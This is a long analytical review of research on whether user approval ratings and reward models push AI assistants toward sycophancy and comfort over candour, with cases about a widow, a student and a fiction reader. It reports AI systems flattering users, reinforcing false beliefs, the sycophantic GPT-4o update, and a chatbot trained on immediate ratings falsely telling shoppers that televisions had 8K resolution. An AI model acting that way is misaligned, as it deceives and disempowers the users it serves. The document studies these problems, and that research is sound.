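The pattern was different when a conversation showed that the harm had already happened. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. These users often expressed regret, and some who had sent a message that Claude wrote said afterwards, "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, which most of them continued to hold. Ratings therefore seem to reflect some of the harms that users recognize, but users can still give a thumbs-up when they don't realize they have been harmed.

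Many of the false beliefs were frightening, such as the belief that the police were watching the user or that the user was the target of organized stalking. Sharma and colleagues don't give separate approval rates for the frightening beliefs. But the category as a whole got above-average approval, which would be surprising if users marked down anything that distressed them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering replies. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited such replies, and kept the 360 most likely to get them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the highest-scoring reply from batches of different sizes. Picking from a larger batch optimizes harder for the score.

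Optimizing for the standard reward model's scores did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. If 30% of replies are disempowering, a reward model that always preferred them would select one from a batch of eight 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94), and a model that always avoided them would almost never select one. If a model's scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the rate would stay at 30% for any batch size. The standard reward model was close to this last case.

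This result deserves as much weight as the thumbs-up data, and it is more relevant to what training does because the reward model compared replies to the same message, which is the comparison that matters in training. The thumbs-up rates compare different conversations by different people, and some kinds of user may give higher ratings, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all topics. But the reward model test used artificial prompts, the AI that classified the replies was inconsistent, and other companies' reward models may behave differently.

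So users can favour a kind of reply that a reward model does not, perhaps because the model's training also rewards honesty and harmlessness. But a reward model that neither favours nor penalises disempowering replies leaves them about as common as before.

### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that such a problem can get past a developer's checks. OpenAI says it finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognized the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

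Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did early users' ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. But some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it had little evidence of a problem besides the testers' impressions. It released the model anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode isn't a clean test of approval ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI could say only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The company still considers users' ratings a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find mistakes without treating thumbs-up ratings as a goal. Even then, someone would have to check whether a grieving user pressed thumbs-down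 because a reply was wrong or because it was painful to read.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI adds that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Some presumably wanted more comfort than the restored version gave, and others wanted more candour.

### Predictable stories

AI fiction is a separate test, because a reader who asks for a story usually hasn't stated an opinion for the assistant to agree with. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured narrative tension by how hard it is to guess a story's ending. Starting a tenth of the way through, they stopped after each sentence and had a language model predict the ending 100 times. A second model compared each prediction with the real ending. If 85 of the 100 predictions are wrong, the story scores 0.85 at that point, and its overall score is the average across the stopping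 points.

They applied this "100-Endings" measure to stories from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur fiction, and stories by the ten leading models on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark. They also collected EQ-Bench's scores, which come from an AI judge that rates stories on 22 criteria.

| Stories | EQ-Bench score out of 100 | Wrong predictions, whole story | Wrong predictions, last fifth |
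|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 79 | 77% | 61% |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 61 | 69% | 31% |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 46 | 66% | 38% |
| Leading AI models | 81–84 | 63% | 22% |

The AI stories got the highest benchmark scores and had the most predictable endings. The difference in predictability was greatest in the last fifth of the stories, where the predictions were right 78% of the time for AI stories and 39% for *New Yorker* stories. Since the benchmark's judge is an AI, its scores don't show that readers preferred the AI stories. To check their measure, Sui and colleagues had five expert readers rate the tension of six generated stories, and the readers' ranking agreed fairly well with the measure's ranking (a correlation of 0.66).

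But tension is only part of what makes a story good. Joy Williams's "The Fellow", a *New Yorker* story, scored 0.40, well below the AI average. Tension also isn't the same as distress. Thrillers are full of tension, and people read them for fun, so predictable endings are poor evidence that AI avoids upsetting its readers.

The results also don't show that approval ratings caused the problem. Sui and colleagues closed about half of the gap between a model's stories and those in *The New Yorker* by giving the model a detailed plan of what to reveal and when. The model could evidently write more suspenseful stories without any change to its training, so part of the shortfall comes from asking for a story in a single prompt.

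Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, looked more directly at the effect of training. He gave 28 open models the openings of professionally written stories and compared the writer's next sentence with each model's. His simplest measure of surprise is the average of −ln(probability) over the words of a sentence, using the probability the model gives each word. If every word has a probability of 37%, the average is 1, and at 14% it is about 2. By this measure, the writers' sentences were two to four times as surprising as the models'.

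Instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually widened the gap. For Gemma-3-4B, the authors' sentences went from 2.2 to 3.9 times as surprising. That fits the idea that training on human preferences makes fiction safer and blander. But the ratio hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In every family it was already above 2 before tuning, so approval can't explain that part of the gap.

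A model also tends to assign high probability to its own sentences, so Sui relies more on a measure of how strongly the story so far predicts the next sentence. Tuning has a less consistent effect on this measure. On the *New Yorker* stories, the gap grew in seven of the eleven pairs of models, shrank in three and stayed the same in one. Instruction tuning also typically includes training on example answers, so even a consistent effect wouldn't show that raters' choices caused it.

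More surprising passages tended to score higher for quality, but the correlations were tiny, between 0.07 and 0.11. The scores came from a reward model trained on experts' preferences, which at least suggests that such models don't have to favour predictable prose. The choice of raters may matter a good deal. For *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. A reward model trained partly on their choices agreed with screenwriters on 68% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Screenwriters probably tolerate bleak scenes more than the average user does, but their choices also reflect coherence and originality, so the 68% doesn't measure how the reward model treats bleakness.

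### Bereaved users

None of these studies compares comforting and candid replies to people in mourning. Sharma and colleagues mention bereavement only as one of several crises in the lives of vulnerable users. Cheng and colleagues studied disputes and decisions, where a reply can endorse or criticize what the user did, but a widow who asks how to stop hurting hasn't done anything that needs to be judged.

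The effect of sycophancy on her is also hard to predict, because it could shorten her grief or prolong it depending on what she happened to say that day. An assistant that went along with her request would offer ways to hurt less. If she wrote instead that she never wanted to stop missing her husband, the same assistant would encourage her grief, even if grieving was wrecking her health.

Some services train or prompt a chatbot with a dead person's messages so that it can imitate them. A widow might find talking to an imitation of her husband comforting, painful or both, and a thumbs-up wouldn't show which. She might value it as a way of remembering him, or because it let her forget for a few minutes that he was dead. A hedonist would care about the difference only if it affected how she felt later. On Parfit's list, which counts being deceived as bad in itself, the forgetting could harm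 her even if she enjoyed it. There is also a practical danger, since users in the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied adopted false beliefs, including that dead people were alive and stalking them.

### Agreement and comfort

The studies of sycophancy mostly compare a reply that agrees with the user and is pleasant to read with one that disagrees and is unpleasant. When the agreeable reply wins, the reason could be the agreement or the pleasantness. Suppose the widow writes that she is right to keep all of her husband's clothes, and that her sister is wrong to want them gone. An assistant could agree or disagree with her, and either reply could soothe or hurt her.

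| | Easier to read | Harder to read |
|---|---|---|
| Takes her side | She is right, and cedar blocks will keep the moths away. | She is right. What does she remember when she opens the wardrobe? |
| Takes her sister's side | Her sister has a point, and a little more space might make the mornings easier. | Her sister has a point, and keeping everything may be a way of not admitting that he is gone. |

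A bias toward agreement would favour the top row, while a bias against painful experience would favour the left column. Cheng and colleagues' results on warmth, the negative emotions that the GPT-4o update reinforced and the frightening beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data all suggest that the top row has the bigger advantage. The charge depends on the left column having an advantage too, and this evidence doesn't rule out a smaller one.

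In some cases, a bias toward agreement would preserve painful experiences. A sycophantic assistant will give only a hint to a student who says she wants to struggle with the problem herself, and it will write a devastating ending for a reader who asks for one. The risk of losing such experiences is greatest when people haven't said they want anything difficult, because the assistant can then rely only on the pooled ratings.

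### A direct test

A direct test would start with a few hundred messages from people like the widow, the student and the reader. For each message, researchers would write two replies that were equally long, clear, accurate and polite, and that agreed with the user equally. One would help through an unpleasant experience and the other through a pleasant one. Researchers would add a third reply that was unpleasant and useless, such as a sarcastic remark, to check that raters can tell worthwhile discomfort from pointless discomfort.

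Several reward models would then score the replies. Christian and colleagues found that reward models use very different scales, with score variances on the same prompt ranging from less than 0.001 to about 12. A half-point gap could be enormous for one model and trivial for another, so researchers would have to divide each gap by the usual spread of that model's scores.

The same replies would also go to people who had the problem in question. Each person would receive one reply at random, rate it at once, and rate it again a month later. Random assignment matters because someone who has read the candid reply can't then find out what it would have been like to get only the soothing one. The measure of bias would be

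bias = (pleasant − painful, rated at once) − (pleasant − painful, rated a month later)

where each term is an average rating. Some invented results on a seven-point scale show why both ratings are necessary.

| Possible finding | Painful, at once | Pleasant, at once | Painful, later | Pleasant, later | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The painful reply was worse | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| People overrate every reply at first | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
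| Quick ratings undervalue the painful reply | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.8 |

Only the last row supports the charge of bias. In the first row, the painful reply gets lower quick ratings and deserves them. In the second, the quick ratings are inaccurate but don't favor either reply. If reward models also scored the painful replies lower in cases like the last row, the bias would have reached the systems used to train assistants. If they scored the two replies equally, as Sharma and colleagues' results suggest they might, the problem would be in users' ratings and could be corrected before it spread.

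The test wouldn't have to be especially large. To detect a bias of a fifth of a standard deviation four times out of five, researchers would need roughly 400 people per reply to finish both ratings, assuming that a person's two ratings correlate at about 0.5. For two replies in each of the three cases, that comes to 2,400 people, almost exactly as many as took part in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The useless replies would need another group, but it could be smaller because their effect should be much larger.

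Having paid raters choose between the same pairs of replies would show whether strangers are more or less willing than users to accept pain on a user's behalf. Researchers could check the student's ratings against a test of what she had learned. No such check exists for the widow or the reader, and people who have gone through something unpleasant may convince themselves it was worthwhile.

Grief would be the hardest case to study. Few ethics boards would let researchers give a deliberately painful reply to someone whose husband died three weeks ago. Researchers could recruit people a year or more after a death who had said they wanted frank conversation, but these are the people most likely to value it. Their responses would be weak evidence about what a widow values when she hasn't slept and has asked only for the pain to stop.

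## Whether later judgement is a better guide

Researchers who test quick ratings against ratings given a month later assume that the later ones are the standard. Many critics of quick approval assume the same. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by a group of Google researchers, makes the general case for this assumption. It argues that developers train assistants on reactions to single replies, but people use them for months or years, and the effects add up.

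The researchers sort these effects into four areas of well-being: thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of identity and control. In each area, something can feel good at once and harm the user later. For example, they cite a year-long study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, which found that AI made cancer specialists more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise. They also warn that people who get constant reassurance from an assistant may find it harder to tolerate disagreement or delay from friends.

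Only some of this supports the claim that approval undervalues unpleasant experience, because people can lose a skill without avoiding anything painful. The point about disagreement supports it best, since putting up with other people is often unpleasant and usually worth it.

The researchers also draw a lesson from recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online. When platforms realized that clicks were a poor measure of what users valued, many started to measure whether users kept coming back. But people also come back out of habit, so a measure taken later isn't necessarily a better guide to what they value.

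### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot about three models. In ordinary RLHF, the rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends and has to guess how the purchase will turn out. What the chatbot says influences that guess, so the chatbot can get a higher score by making the shopper too hopeful.

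In hindsight simulation, the shopper first decides what to buy. A separate model then simulates the outcome, such as whether a television the shopper bought meets their needs, and the rater sees that outcome before judging the conversation. The simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulator sometimes makes mistakes.

Liang and colleagues used a large language model as the shopper, the simulator and the rater during training. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while its advice got worse. In one case, it said two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots. They scored each choice −1 for an item that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

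| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were nearly identical, although one gave much worse advice. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect what matters to people, but it doesn't show that they are biased against unpleasant experiences. The more honest chatbot presumably disappointed people more often by telling them that no television met their needs, yet they initially rated it almost as highly.

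Hindsight also works well here because the shopper discovers a fact. Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurants and online courses, where a simulator can check a choice against a list of features. For the widow, the simulator would have to predict how she will feel about a reply in a month. A language model might base that prediction on the popular but poorly supported belief that mourners must suffer now to recover later. Training would then favour the candid reply because of this mistake.

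### Asking the same people again

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collect later ratings from real users instead of simulating them. Their browser extension, BITE, asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. If they later open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, BITE shows them the conversation again and asks whether they would change their ratings.

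Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of their trust in a reply in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe that had looked fine on the screen, but needed help from YouTube and ended up with less food than expected.

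Of the five reported qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant overall change, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. Most of the conversations were about homework, and 44 hours is too short for many benefits or harms to appear. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that they can't tell whether people's judgement improved, their expectations changed, or they showed hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious all along.

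### Following users for weeks

Several controlled trials have measured how people are doing after days or weeks, as well as what they think of the AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 60% of those who had discussed hobbies.

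Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Unpleasant conversations, then, don't always make people better off later. If these had, we might expect the group that discussed problems to have had higher well-being than the other group by then.

However, everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Luettgau and colleagues also measured well-being mainly through mood, anxiety, depression and satisfaction. Someone who rightly decided to leave a bad job might still have been anxious three weeks later.

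In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was formal and distant.

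After the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown a little tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. At that rate, the lead would have vanished after about eleven more conversations, but the trial ended before then.

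Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking AI. The preference weakened over time but never reversed, so a reward model trained on ratings from the final week would still have favoured the relationship-seeking versions, only less strongly.

About 23% of all participants also came to like their AI less while becoming more attached to it. Those with relationship-seeking versions felt sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew over the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet these versions made no detectable difference to people's emotional health or social lives. If a company waited a month and then measured how much users wanted to continue, it would reward the version that people had grown attached to without detectable benefit.

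Even later ratings of an assistant can miss a harm that users don't connect with the assistant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks. Throughout, people with the sycophantic AI felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. But at the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and the measure was exploratory. If the difference is real, these users' ratings of the assistant after three weeks would not have revealed it, because they still liked the assistant and may have blamed their friends.

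Ratings can also change because people get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them changed mostly because of repeated use, whether or not it knew anything about them. A later rating therefore reflects familiarity with the assistant as well as the results of its advice.

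People sometimes benefit later from what they approved of at first. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about a breakup gave it 7.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. People who only completed a survey gave their app 5.8. The study, which followed up after a week, also reports a sustained reduction in distress. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that a well-being tool for students increased their resilience and reduced their loneliness over a semester. Developers built both systems for a particular problem, which may be why they did better than a general chatbot.

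Of these cases, a breakup is the most like the widow's, and people seem to have liked the help that worked. But a person can reasonably want to get over a former partner completely, and few widows want that.

### Justifying what one has been through

Later ratings have their own biases, including one that favours painful experiences whether or not they were worth it. *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) describes an experiment in which 63 college women were invited to join a discussion group about the psychology of sex. Some first had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the male experimenter. Others read five milder words, and the rest read nothing. All then listened to the same recorded discussion, which the researchers had made as dull as possible.

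The women who had taken the embarrassing test gave the discussion and its members a total of 195 points across 17 scales. Those who read the milder words gave 171, and those who read nothing gave 167. Aronson and Mills explained this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict. Thinking that you have suffered for something worthless is uncomfortable, and you can relieve the discomfort by deciding that it wasn't worthless.

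Everyone heard the same recording, so the embarrassment raised the ratings without improving the discussion. By the same process, a student who spends half an hour on a useless hint might later say that the struggle taught her a lot.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with changes. In *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson replaced the obscene words with electric shocks to rule out other explanations, such as the words making people more interested in sex. Stronger shocks increased liking for the group only when people received them as an initiation. In *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, Kamau tested 70 people and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether they also got a separate reward for finishing it.

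The effect is less clear outside the laboratory. *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (Lodewijkx and Syroit, 2001) compared two Dutch student organizations. One made new members spend a week at a campsite digging ditches, with little food or sleep and roll calls that lasted up to four hours. The other's initiation was much milder. The severe initiation didn't make students like their group more, and in both organizations students in a worse mood tended to like the group less. The organizations also differed in many other ways, including size and politics, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. However, the prolonged hardship it studied is closer to grief than the few minutes of embarrassment used in the laboratory.

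Cognitive dissonance, the theory behind the effect, has also lost some support. In a well-known experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and those who feel they chose to write it are expected to change their minds more. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* questions whether such experiments provide robust evidence for the theory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees did change their attitudes, but the results for students who had a choice contradicted the original experiment. These studies did not test initiations, so people may still justify their past efforts, perhaps for a reason other than dissonance.

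*Does effort increase or decrease reward valuation?* (2024) reports that effort made people value a reward more when they felt in control, and less when they felt little control. If this applies to conversations with an assistant, later ratings are most likely to be inflated for hardships people chose, such as a long, bleak novel. The widow didn't choose her loss, so she may have less need to believe the pain was worthwhile.

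### Memory, growth and getting used to things

People also remember unpleasant experiences inaccurately. In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly, though it still hurt. When asked which trial they would repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain in total.

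Kahneman proposed that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose one student struggles with a problem for 40 minutes at a discomfort of 6 out of 10, which drops to 2 when she solves it. Another student struggles for 10 minutes at 5 and gives up. If memory averages the peak and the end, the first student remembers a discomfort of 4 and the second remembers 5, even though the first student's discomfort was more intense and lasted about four times as long.

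This bias makes a struggle look better in hindsight if it ended in success and worse if it ended badly, so it doesn't always favour painful experiences. A student who learned a lot from a problem she never solved might undervalue the hint a month later, as she did on the day.

People who have been through something terrible often say it made them stronger or wiser. In 2009 Patricia Frazier and colleagues checked such reports against measurements from before the event. They surveyed more than 1,500 students twice, two months apart, and 122 of them experienced a trauma in between. The growth these students reported was largely unrelated to how much they had changed on measures such as close relationships and a sense of purpose. Those who reported more growth also tended to have become more distressed, so some may have been trying to comfort themselves.

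A widow might therefore sincerely say that a candid reply helped her grow, whether or not it did. But two months may be too short for real growth, and a questionnaire about relationships and purpose could easily miss what a particular mourner has learned.

People can also adjust what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences. He distinguished them from wants that people change deliberately and from wants that change because people learn something. One sign of adaptation is that the preference reverses when the options change back, as it would if the fox wanted the grapes again once someone lowered the branch.

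In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in India who had put up with violence, hunger or unfair pay without feeling that anyone had wronged them. She argued that their satisfaction was poor evidence that their lives were going well, and proposed judging lives instead by a list of important capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and without fear of assault.

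Adaptation can distort people's approval of comfort as well as of suffering. A lonely person who has talked only to an AI companion for a year may say that it suits them better than friends, much as people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want more of what they had been given. A widow who has had only candid replies may come to think that grief has to hurt. One way to apply Elster's test is to offer each of them the alternative and see whether the preference lasts. Without such a test, a critic could dismiss anyone's contentment as adaptation.

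These biases make results from the test that compares quick and later ratings harder to interpret. In the example where the test found a bias, the painful reply's rating rose by 0.8 over a month while the pleasant one's stayed the same. People may have undervalued the painful reply at first, or they may have talked themselves into valuing it later. The test's useless replies could help separate these explanations. If their rating also rose, from 2.0 to 2.5 for example, then rationalization or fading memory would probably account for about 0.5 of the 0.8. This correction would be rough, because people may justify a hard conversation more than they would a pointless insult.

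### How much the later score should count

Even two perfectly honest ratings can conflict. Suppose a user gives response A a score of 8 now and would give it 4 in a month, while response B would get 5 now and 8 in a month. If w is the share of the weight that goes to the later score, the totals are

A = 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w

B = 5(1 − w) + 8w = 5 + 3w

B wins if 5 + 3w is greater than 8 − 4w, so w must be more than 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights, B wins by 6.5 to 6. If w is 40%, A wins by 6.4 to 6.2.

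If part of B's later score is rationalization, B needs more weight on that score to win:

| Points of B's later score that are rationalization | B's corrected later score | Weight the later score needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | More than 43% |
| 1 | 7 | More than 50% |
| 2 | 6 | More than 60% |
| 3 | 5 | More than 75% |

No data set can determine the right weight. Researchers could ask people how much their future opinion should count, but people might answer differently in a month, and someone would have to choose which answer to use. Developers can also choose a weight without noticing. Liang and colleagues define a user's benefit as a sum over time, with a discount factor that reduces the value of later outcomes. If each day counts 1% less than the one before, a score given after 30 days counts about 74% as much as one given today, and A has a slightly higher total than B. If each day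 counts only 0.5% less, the later score counts 86% as much, and B has the higher total.

Theories of well-being differ on what should determine the weight of each score. For a hedonist, it depends on how much pleasure and pain the score represents. If response A's 8 describes one pleasant evening and response B's later 8 describes a whole month, the later score should count for far more. If the later score is only an opinion the user forms when a survey arrives, it should count for very little. A hedonist would also count the comfort of rationalization as a benefit. On this view, a widow who wrongly believes that her suffering made her wiser is better off if the belief makes her happier.

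A desire theorist would ask why the score changed. If the student raised her score for the hint because she found she could do the next problem, her later desire is better informed and should count for more. Her later desire shouldn't count for more if she raised the score only because she can't bear to have wasted half an hour. But if a reader's tastes have changed, each score may accurately reflect what she wanted at the time. A theory that counts only present desires then needs another rule for choosing between the two desires.

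An objective-list theorist would treat both ratings only as evidence of what is good for a person. An exam would give better evidence than either rating about whether the hint helped the student. If the widow's sorrow was good because her husband's death merited it, it was good when she felt it, whether or not she approves of it a month later. Nor would her approval make pointless suffering good.

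L. W. Sumner's theory is the strongest support for the later score, because after a month the user has had time to find out what the response led to. But on his view, satisfaction counts only if the person would still be satisfied after learning the relevant facts, including facts about how people come to approve of their own suffering. A researcher could describe Aronson and Mills's experiment to the user who gave response B an 8 and ask whether she wants to change her score.

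## What assistants could be trained toward instead, and who decides

Researchers have proposed training assistants toward later events in the user's life, the norms of the assistant's role, or people's considered values instead of ratings, and companies have written documents that describe how their models should behave. Somebody still has to choose the outcome, the norm or the wording, and that person may know less than users do about what is good for them.

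### A mode for well-being

In *Position*, Ashton Anderson and three colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Companies would still aim for immediate preference in tasks such as coding and summarizing, where people can judge success at once. In the new mode, users would choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would give a brief reason based on the user's goals or on evidence, and the user could overrule it.

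The student could choose the concierge for the full solution or the coach for a hint. The widow might want a collaborator one night and a concierge the next. The reader would gain the least, because the proposal is mainly about emotional support and life guidance. A request for a story would probably go to the ordinary assistant.

Developers training such a mode would have to reward more than the next reply. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to do so. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective, or giving support without endorsing what the user believes. Researchers would still need to check that these features lead to better outcomes. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that ended in less regret or greater clarity, which requires waiting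 for people to report back.

A method of intermediate cost uses a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. Each reply then earns

credit = prediction after the reply − prediction before it

Suppose the model first predicts that the student will score 60% on her exam. The prediction rises to 66% after a hint and falls to 64% after a confusing explanation. She then solves the problem with a last hint and later scores 72% on the exam. If the last credit uses her real score, the three credits are +6, −2 and +8. They add up to 12, the difference between her real score and the first prediction. The predictions in between cancel out, so errors in them can't change which conversation earns the most total credit. Her annoyance at the hint doesn't reduce the assistant's total credit unless it affects her score.

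Anderson and colleagues point out that this technique helps assign credit but doesn't specify the goal. Someone still has to choose the exam score as the goal. For the widow, a model that predicted her mood in six months might reward different replies from one that predicted whether she would regret how she had mourned. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and say that their proposal doesn't require any particular theory of well-being, but choosing a questionnaire roughly amounts to choosing a theory.

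They also answer four objections. One is that ordinary preference training produces assistants that most people find pleasant and useful, while an assistant trained for well-being might moralize and drive people away. They reply that the ordinary assistant can remain the default. This protects people who don't want a coach, but it doesn't help people who never open the menu to choose another mode, and someone asking how to stop hurting is unlikely to compare modes first.

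Another objection is that long-term outcomes are hard to measure and that tracking them threatens privacy. Anderson and colleagues would collect as little data as possible, only from volunteers, and they note that companies already train toward engagement and retention without auditing the long-term effects. Relying on volunteers could still bias the results. For example, mourners who answer a survey six weeks later may be the ones coping well enough to answer it.

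Critics may also object that any idea of well-being imposes somebody's values. Anderson and colleagues respond that users would be free to choose a role, hear the reasons for a challenge and reject it. They concede that defaults, labels and menu design would still steer people, and want companies to audit these too.

The last objection is that menus and instructions could solve the problem without changing training. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained on approval to keep working against such instructions. They may be right, but they don't test this, and instructions can achieve a lot. In Sui and colleagues' study of predictable stories, a detailed plan closed about half the gap between AI fiction and *The New Yorker* without retraining.

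### The norms of a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are a poor target even when people report them accurately. A preference only ranks one option above another. If the student prefers the full solution, the ranking doesn't show whether she is tired, dislikes physics or thinks she will learn more from reading it. Without knowing her reason, an assistant can't tell what she would want for next week's problem. Yet in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

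Some values may also be impossible to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where you risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. You might prefer neither without thinking them equally good. You can tell the difference by slightly improving one option. If the widow thought the soothing and candid replies were exactly equal, she would choose the soothing one once its wording improved. If she can't weigh comfort against candour, better wording won't make her prefer it.

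A reward model can't represent this, because one score is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. It would give the two replies equal scores whether half of the raters firmly preferred each one or every rater felt torn and guessed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead train an assistant toward standards that suit its role. They think a good general assistant doesn't assume it knows what people want. It helps people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and recognizes that their values can take priority over their immediate requests. Developers could teach these standards with methods much like RLHF. Paid raters already tend to judge whether a reply is helpful or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it. Developers could ask them which reply a good assistant would give, train a separate reward model for each value, and adjust how much each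 one counts depending on the situation.

Such an assistant might offer to help the widow get through tonight or to talk with her about her husband, and let her choose. It could also support a reader who is trying to like difficult fiction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want assistants to let people's values grow, and they mention practising an art form to appreciate it better.

They are less convincing about the student. They count maths homework among the narrow tasks for which a single score is acceptable, because people usually know how to trade correctness against length. But in the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who could get answers from GPT-4 did worse on the later exam, a harm that a score for correctness and length would have missed.

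The right standard for the student also depends on the role she has given the assistant. People use the same chatbot as a tutor, who should often withhold an answer, and as a librarian, who should hand over the book that contains it.

### Structured models of values

In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which represent values in a structured form, with rules for what counts as a value and how values relate to each other. One example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people who at first wanted to tell her that the Bible forbids it later focused on whether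 she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. The researchers combine these judgements into a network, and an algorithm identifies the values that participants consider wisest. Human or AI raters could use those values to choose replies for training. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

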